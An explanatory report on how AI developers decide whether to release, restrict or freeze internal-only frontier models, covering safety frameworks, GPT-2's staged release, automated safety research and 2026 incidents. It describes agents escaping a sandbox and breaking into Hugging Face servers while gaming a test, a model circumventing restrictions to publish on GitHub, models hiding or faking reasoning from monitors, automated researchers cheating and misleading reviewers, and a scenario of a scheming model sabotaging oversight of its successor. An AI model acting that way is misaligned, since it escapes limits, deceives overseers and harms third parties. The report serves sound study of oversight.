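# Internal-only frontier AI models: how companies and governments decide whether to release, restrict or freeze them

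## Internal-only models and the choices a developer has

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build these models often have one in house that is stronger than anything they sell. Such a model is internal-only when the company's own staff and systems use it for practical work and no one outside the company can. The company may later sell the model or keep it internal long term. It can also give a few vetted organisations access, stop using the model, or stop training it.

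In late 2026 staff at two of the leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models, while others were unconvinced and wanted training to stop.

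Mills attributes this to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and names none of them. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but readers can't tell from it what share of the staff holds either view, or how many of the sources had worked with the models. The most alarmed employees are presumably the most likely to talk to a reporter.

Both companies replied, and neither denied that the debate is going on, at least in what Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. This is apparently the six-week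 delay that the Greek site InfoCom reports, citing TechCrunch, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic says it decided on that delay independently of any security incident.

### From training to general release

A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Developers test the model during training and again afterwards, usually in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited access to files, tools and networks.

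On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. In the research stage the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think a model's good behaviour alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection.

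Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. Employees start using the model for ordinary work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT, and the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. The company also learns how the model behaves in real work, which it can't learn from a sandbox, and uses this when deciding on release.

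OpenAI's last stage, external deployment, can be split into two decisions, restricted access and general release. Under restricted access, vetted outside organisations can use the model, or its strongest capabilities, but the public can't. OpenAI has two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, some of whom will try hard to make it do harm.

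Nothing obliges a developer to move a model through all of these stages, and it can hold back at any of them:

| Point in the model's life | Going ahead | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Start or continue the training run | Delay the run, train at smaller scale, or freeze training |
| After testing | Begin internal deployment | Keep the model in the sandbox for study, retrain it, or freeze its use |
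| Internal deployment | Offer the model to outsiders | Keep it internal-only, cut back staff access, or freeze its use |
| Restricted access | Move to general release | Keep the group small, or withdraw access |
| General release | Keep the model on offer | Reserve the strongest capabilities for vetted users, or withdraw the model |

Some of the people Mills describes favour a mixed approach, in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for enterprise work, science or mathematics. Business Today, summarising the same report, adds the researchers' objection that testing and using the models internally also carries risks.

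### Withholding a model and freezing it

Deciding not to release a model is different from deciding not to use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a limited number of staff had been using a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The pause took an internal-only model out of use, so nothing changed for the public.

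A developer can also freeze training without changing how its models are used. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. According to the rest of the statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, smaller training runs and tests were continuing so that the company could check its safeguards before going ahead. A broader halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around a network restriction.

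Stopping a model quickly also takes engineering. OpenAI now has a system called the Control Room that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into a particular program. OpenAI attributes the delay to stored permission checks and is trying to reduce it to zero. The developer can freeze use of the model this way while still working out what went wrong.

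The distinction matters because a model can do damage without being released or even deployed internally. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and it acted during a security test. Neither withholding it from the public nor barring staff from using it for practical work would have prevented the break-in.

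### Misalignment, thresholds and safety cases

Four terms recur in these decisions. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend. In the standard example, from reinforcement learning, a model bypasses a safety restriction because cheating earns a higher score. Mills notes that more capable systems get better at this. A misaligned model need not be malicious, and it may be doing exactly the task its developer set.

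A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Under the approach described in a UK government paper on emerging safety processes, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections aren't in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

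A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before deploying it externally, and safeguards against misalignment before deploying it internally at large scale. At Critical, OpenAI's obligations begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

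OpenAI's written policy has provided for a freeze on training since at least April 2025, although OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the freeze. At that time, the company had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it had one. By August 2026, it was warning that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the framework. The 2025 text is still useful for understanding how a framework works, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's current rules.

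The last term is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a specific activity with a model is acceptably safe. It is supposed to show that the developer has the stronger safeguards that a threshold calls for. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The safety case for such a run would cover the technical safeguards, the operating rules and the investigation of past misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. It also expects the process to slow its releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

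### The staged release of GPT-2

Before any of this vocabulary was in common use, OpenAI drew public attention to withholding a language model for the first time when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs of text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but OpenAI released only a version with 124 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes fears that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abusive posts on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such systems.

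OpenAI then released the larger versions in steps, starting with a model of 355 million parameters in May and one of 774 million in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the full model, with its code and weights (the trained parameters), to 5 November. Before that release, four research organisations studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI, an early form of restricted access.

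Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI saw the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since it added little to what people could already download. But a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

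That last finding is hard to interpret. The delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and we can't know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, defended the exercise mainly as a precedent, arguing that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

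The staged release of GPT-2 had some effect as a precedent. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington staged the release of their own text generator, Grover, and Hugging Face took a similar approach. But withholding GPT-2 delayed other developers by some months at most, and probably by less if they were determined. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and by November other developers had released larger models. Later attempts at staging could fail even faster. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

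### From misuse to control

Every harm on OpenAI's 2019 list would require someone with bad intentions. On that view, keeping the full GPT-2 inside OpenAI was the safest choice and the only precaution needed.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned separately for malicious users who exploit a model to cause severe harm and for misaligned models that cause such harm by themselves. Misalignment became the main concern in 2026. When OpenAI explained its pause in RL training that August, it argued that a more capable model is also riskier to build and test inside the company. It did not mention fake news or phishing. The company paused to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring of the models inside them.

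To monitor models, developers have relied on them writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a person or another program can spot a dangerous plan. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning, or produce a misleading version that satisfies the monitor. That claim rests on anonymous testimony, but OpenAI's public position is consistent with it. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Under its proposal, the test at the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

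Misuse is still a reason to restrict models. OpenAI filters requests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its vetted-access programmes exist largely to keep strong capabilities away from attackers. Keeping a model internal-only removes most of the danger from outsiders, apart from theft, though insiders could still abuse it. But it doesn't reduce the danger that the developer can't control the model, and giving the model access to the company's code and systems may well add to that danger. This would explain why the argument at OpenAI and Anthropic isn't only about release. An employee who worries mainly about outsiders can accept a model that never leaves the company, while one who doubts that the company can control its models has a reason to want the training stopped.

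## What using a model only inside the company gains and risks

The most obvious gain from keeping a model internal-only is that outsiders can't misuse it. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use has serious risks of its own, but agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms by outside users.

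Keeping a model back also gives the developer time to build safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).

Staff who use a model also run into failures that tests miss, as happened with the long-running model that OpenAI took out of internal use in July 2026. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, trained the model not to take unwanted actions without permission, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests built from actual failures probably resemble future failures more closely than tests invented in advance. This is a good reason to let at least a few employees use a model before anyone else does.

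Anthropic hopes that models will do enough of the safety research to keep that research on pace with progress in capabilities.

### Models as safety researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a limited version of this idea at Anthropic. They set up agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers and had them fix one alignment failure at a time in a small open-weight model, which anyone can download. The ten failures were:

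- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- complying with harmful requests in disguise, known as jailbreaks
- following instructions that someone has hidden in the data the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that the model's source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored)
- concealing uncertainty

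Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues barred agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on benchmark data, and threw out any method that significantly damaged the target model's general abilities.

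The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the original model scores 60% and the retrained one 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. A method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, which made it harder to get a high score by doing well on a single benchmark.

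According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one published method.

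For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

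The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone inflates it. The comparison Anthropic highlights is even more lopsided. It has Claude closing 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour, so it could be well worth using even if it were somewhat worse than a person.

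It is less clear that any of this needs an internal-only model. Anthropic has released Opus 4.8 and published the study's code, so outsiders could run similar experiments. One further experiment did depend on inside access, because Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best of them used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This experiment is closer to what a developer would want from an automated safety researcher, which is a model that helps align its stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that supplied the final score, so the 65% probably overstates how well it did.

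All of these results concern failures that somebody has already described and can measure. A failure that is new, very rare or too minor in weaker models to have attracted attention has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, in ten it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a stronger model might.

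### How much AI research models already do

Companies already use their models for much of the work of building new ones. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and human review of that code had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected faster progress, predicting 90% within three to six months in March 2025.

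Research requires deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the evidence on models' ability to do both in a 2026 report. It cites Anthropic findings covering eight months, which suggest that the company's models have quickly become good at open-ended tasks from its technical staff. These tasks have no clear specification, so the model has to come up with several approaches and choose among them. IFP considers the evidence on this kind of judgement less clear than the evidence on coding.

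According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that more than 99% of the tasks will be automated by 2032. Evidence that automation is already making models improve faster is mixed. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its recent Mythos models are on a steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, for example if data runs short or if gains on checkable problems like mathematics don't carry over to messier ones.

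### When safety and capability work both speed up

A model that is very good at safety research can usually do capability research as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards for the next capability level need 12 months of work and the company will reach that level in 9, so the safeguards will be three months late. If a new internal model triples the speed of both efforts, the safeguards will take 4 months and the company will reach the next level in 3. The safeguards will then be only one month late, but capability work will make as much progress in that month as it used to make in three.

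| Effect of the model | Safeguards ready | Next capability level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months late |
| Both three times as fast | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month late |
| Both three times as fast, with a two-month freeze on capability work | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month early |
| Only safety work three times as fast | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months early |
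| Safety work twice as fast, capability work three times | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months late |

If *s* is the speed-up in safety work and *c* the speed-up in capability work, the safeguards are ready in time only when 12/*s* is no more than 9/*c*, so *s* must be at least 4/3 of *c*. If safety work goes three times as fast, capability work can run at up to 2.25 times its original speed. The company can keep some of the acceleration, but it must hold capability work below the pace the model makes possible, or freeze it for a while.

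There is some reason to expect an unfavorable ratio if nobody intervenes. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Harder failures might appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each attempt take far longer. The need for human review also limits how much time automation can save. If people must do three of the example's 12 months of work themselves, tripling the speed of the rest cuts the total to six months, not four. Review can slow capability work too, but a company in a hurry might be more willing to cut it there.

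A company can counter this by moving people and computing power into safety. IFP similarly proposes that developers identify the riskiest kinds of automated research in advance and, past a threshold, shift resources from them to safety work or to getting existing models into wider use.

In this simplified example, the 12 months of safety work is a known list of tasks that researchers can start today. If some failures appear only in the stronger model, researchers can't study them until that model exists, and an early freeze would delay that work. This favours training the next model and then pausing before wide internal use, provided the company can contain that model during training and testing.

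### Misaligned models and their successors

Stix and colleagues are most worried about what happens if the model doing the research is itself misaligned. Their scenario concerns scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Training leaves a model misaligned, perhaps because it rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because good behaviour in training didn't carry over to real work.
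2. The company uses the model for AI research. To do the job well it needs computing power and access to the company's code, and perhaps to training data and monitoring systems.
3. The model gets good results, so staff give it more freedom and check less of its work.
4. It uses its position to alter the next model's training, sabotage safety research that might expose it, or weaken the monitoring.
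5. The next model inherits the problem and takes over the research, with more ability and at least as much access.

A model could learn to evade oversight even if it did not start with a goal of gaining power. Stix and colleagues imagine a model with the broad task of improving AI research, which lengthy ethics reviews and legal checks slow down. Each time the model quietly works around one of these obstacles and makes progress, training may reinforce the workaround. Over many rounds, evading oversight could become a habit that the model applies to other tasks.

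This scenario is hypothetical. Nobody has publicly shown a model secretly steering its successor's training, but there is better evidence for the early steps. OpenAI's investigation of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to it, and that the training had then reinforced them. One model can also already shape the next. In the Sonnet 5 experiment, a weaker model wrote the data that trained a stronger one. Humans had set up the checks there and could compare the result with a model they had trained themselves. Secret steering would be harder to detect if the automated researcher had also written the checks.

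Stix and colleagues add that internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. Companies also have less reason to add safeguards to a model that only their staff use, because safeguards tend to make a model less useful and flaws in an internal tool do less damage to sales and reputation than flaws in a public product. Stix and colleagues had little evidence of actual practice in 2025, because companies disclosed almost nothing about it.

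### Progress that outsiders can't see

If automated research speeds up, people outside the company may not notice. Stix and colleagues illustrate such a speedup with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a given result needs as methods improve. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples each year and suppose that an internal model raises this to a ninefold yearly gain. Efficiency would then triple in six months (9^0.5 = 3), so the company would make a year's progress at the old rate in half the time.

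They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it triples the yearly multiplier, which only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed, as in the 12-and-9-month example, would mean a 27-fold gain each year and a year's progress in four months. Neither figure is a forecast. Stix and colleagues also assume that the company keeps replacing its automated researcher with a better one, which would keep raising the rate.

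A company that sped up its AI development by building data centres would leave visible signs, such as construction and power contracts, but software improvements might not leave any. Outsiders normally learn how capable models are by using them, which they can't do with an internal-only model. Epoch AI found no recent speed-up, but its measurements depend largely on models that outsiders can test, so a speed-up confined to internal models might not appear until the companies released them.

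The company itself would also find progress at this speed hard to manage. If each new model replaced the last within weeks, staff would have little time to test one before using it to develop the next.

### Power in a few hands, and theft

An internal-only model gives its developer an ability nobody else has, and the developer's lead grows as long as it keeps improving the model without releasing it. IFP thinks this lead could give the company large economic power, or an advantage in a narrower field such as hacking or persuasion. It calls the risk speculative but notes that companies have often used imbalances of power to cause widespread harm.

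The risks and benefits depend largely on who inside the company can use the model. Stix and colleagues consider access for all staff, for selected teams, and for a handful of leaders. Restricting access makes careless use less likely, but fewer people then know what the model can do or what their colleagues are using it for. Their extreme case is an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, uses an unreleased model to gain political power or even stage a coup. Today, this would take many accomplices, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. With capable enough models, they argue, a small group could do without most of those people.

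An employee could secretly use a powerful model for private ends without any new breakthrough. METR lists this as one of the main dangers of internal use, and argues that society probably doesn't want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such systems. A coup would be a more extreme case, and nothing reported in 2026 comes close to one.

A model can be stolen even if no one in the company uses it. A developer can stop most misuse by withdrawing the model from customers or staff, but the weights remain on its servers. METR therefore considers training much harder to reverse than either release or internal use. Secrecy may help a little, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they haven't heard of. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Keeping a model internal-only, or freezing its use or further training, therefore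 does little to prevent theft unless the company also secures or deletes the weights.

### Harm before release

METR argues that these risks call for safety measures well before release. Many safety policies in early 2025 centred on tests shortly before release, which makes sense for a product that mainly endangers its users. It makes less sense for a model that employees can misuse, thieves can steal or the company can lose control of, because the model may have been in use for months before those tests. METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens, for which researchers need strict security from the start. It wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure the weights early, and at the very least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

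The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face confirmed much of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages, divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for answers. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated how the agents had worked together.

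No human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't raise their scores.

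The number of agents may have made matters worse. OpenAI found that agents adopted one another's goals, and that one agent recognised an action as unauthorised and paused until another told it to go ahead. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found a similar but milder effect, in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A company can run many copies of an internal-only model at once, so tests on one copy may understate the risk.

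OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Outside investigators have looked less closely at the earlier failures. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

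OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training, testing and internal use. According to The Tribune, OpenAI says the new system could have warned its security team more than 30 hours before the break-in, based on a simulation of the incident. That was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong. The September incident that led OpenAI to halt training was a better test. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later. This is a big improvement in detection, although the model still got out.

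The long-running model that OpenAI had taken out of internal use also caused a smaller incident. While working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark, it found a way to improve the results, which OpenAI had told it to report only in Slack. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions and posted its work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to prevent this, whereas earlier models had given up. The post seems to have done little harm, but a model this persistent could have published something much more sensitive.

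Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, have also reported cybersecurity incidents. IFP sees these and OpenAI's incidents as a sign that companies already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models. It warns that if progress becomes much faster, their controls could fall even further behind.

The Hugging Face and GitHub incidents support METR's warning, but they support its proposed remedy less clearly. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of the kind of dangerous ability that METR wants companies to look for earlier. Earlier testing is still worthwhile, because a developer that doesn't test may discover such abilities in a worse setting, but it also means the sandbox must be secure sooner.

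### What the public loses

Withholding a model also deprives the public of what it could have done, which for the most capable models might include faster economic growth and new cures, benefits that IFP mentions when discussing slower AI development. Computing power used to run the model as an internal researcher isn't available to serve customers. A company can recover some of the benefit by selling what the model produces, such as a drug candidate or a mathematical result, but then the company chooses which problems get attention.

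Outsiders also lose the chance to examine the model. After a general release, independent researchers and millions of users find faults that the developer's staff missed or had reason to play down. With an internal-only model, the public mostly has to rely on the developer's account. The Hugging Face incident became public because it affected another company, and it is hard to know how many failures stay within a developer's network.

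Finally, people have less time to prepare. METR gives the example of an unrestricted image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know it exists have less reason to be suspicious of images, so anyone with access can fool them more easily. The same applies to hacking, where the time to prepare may be short. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Organisations that hear about an ability only when somebody releases a model with it will have lost months they could have spent strengthening their defences. METR doesn't ask companies to announce every new capability immediately. It compares the problem to a newly discovered software flaw, which can be disclosed responsibly without publishing the details as soon as someone finds it.

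## The tests and evidence required before internal use and before release

Developers' safety frameworks have a lot in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to test models at set points, to draw out their full abilities in those tests, and to halt development if a model gains a dangerous ability before the safeguards for it are ready. The frameworks differ more in how much evidence they require before a company's own staff can use a model. OpenAI has changed its process substantially since August 2026 and published much of the detail, so its models are the easiest to follow from training to release.

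### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that nobody could have caused in the same way with 2021 tools. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion didn't meet these criteria, so OpenAI now handles it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

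Each of the three areas that qualified has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a way that has no precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
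| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months in which each new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

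A model at High needs safeguards before deployment and one at Critical needs them during development, but the detailed requirements at High vary by risk area. For biology, OpenAI must protect the model against theft, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Cybersecurity is the only area where High also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For self-improvement, the only listed requirement at High is security.

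This gap is strange because a model that speeds up AI research does so mostly inside the company. OpenAI suggested a partial remedy, which was to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any area. But it listed this only as a possible response to models that can act alone for long periods, a capability it was still researching.

OpenAI only has to have "specified" adequate safeguards to end the halt required at Critical, which is easier than building them. But elsewhere the framework requires that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which presumably means they have to exist and work.

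### From test results to a decision

Under the 2025 framework, a model goes through the following steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, for which it has decided in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation.
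3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, further tests or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

The automated tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people often find ways to get more out of a model later. The biological weapons tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work.

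A deeper investigation can involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. For Astra's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments.

The Safeguards Report has to support different claims for different dangers. Against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses to help them, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. Against a misaligned model, it can argue that:

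- the model isn't able to cause the harm by itself
- its values hold up in unfamiliar situations
- it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out
- human and AI oversight would stop it
- it lacks the permissions and connections it would need

The first group of claims is fairly easy to support for an internal-only model, since nobody outside the company can use it. The case for its safety then depends mainly on the second group. The simplest claim in that group is that the model is too weak to do the damage, but this is becoming less true of frontier models.

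It isn't clear how strong the evidence has to be. OpenAI sets an efficacy target for each safeguard, but no maximum probability of severe harm for the model as a whole. It also makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the test scores inform but don't determine.

OpenAI also has some discretion over which models go through the process. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and it covers internal-only agents if they represent a substantial increase in capability. OpenAI may also select a model for the process during development if it expects severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

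### The rules OpenAI added in August 2026

The process above assumes that OpenAI can tell roughly how capable a model is before deciding how to protect it. The Hugging Face break-in in July showed that this assumption can fail. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

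OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, whatever the model's test results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system. Small programs called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble at every token, the piece of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

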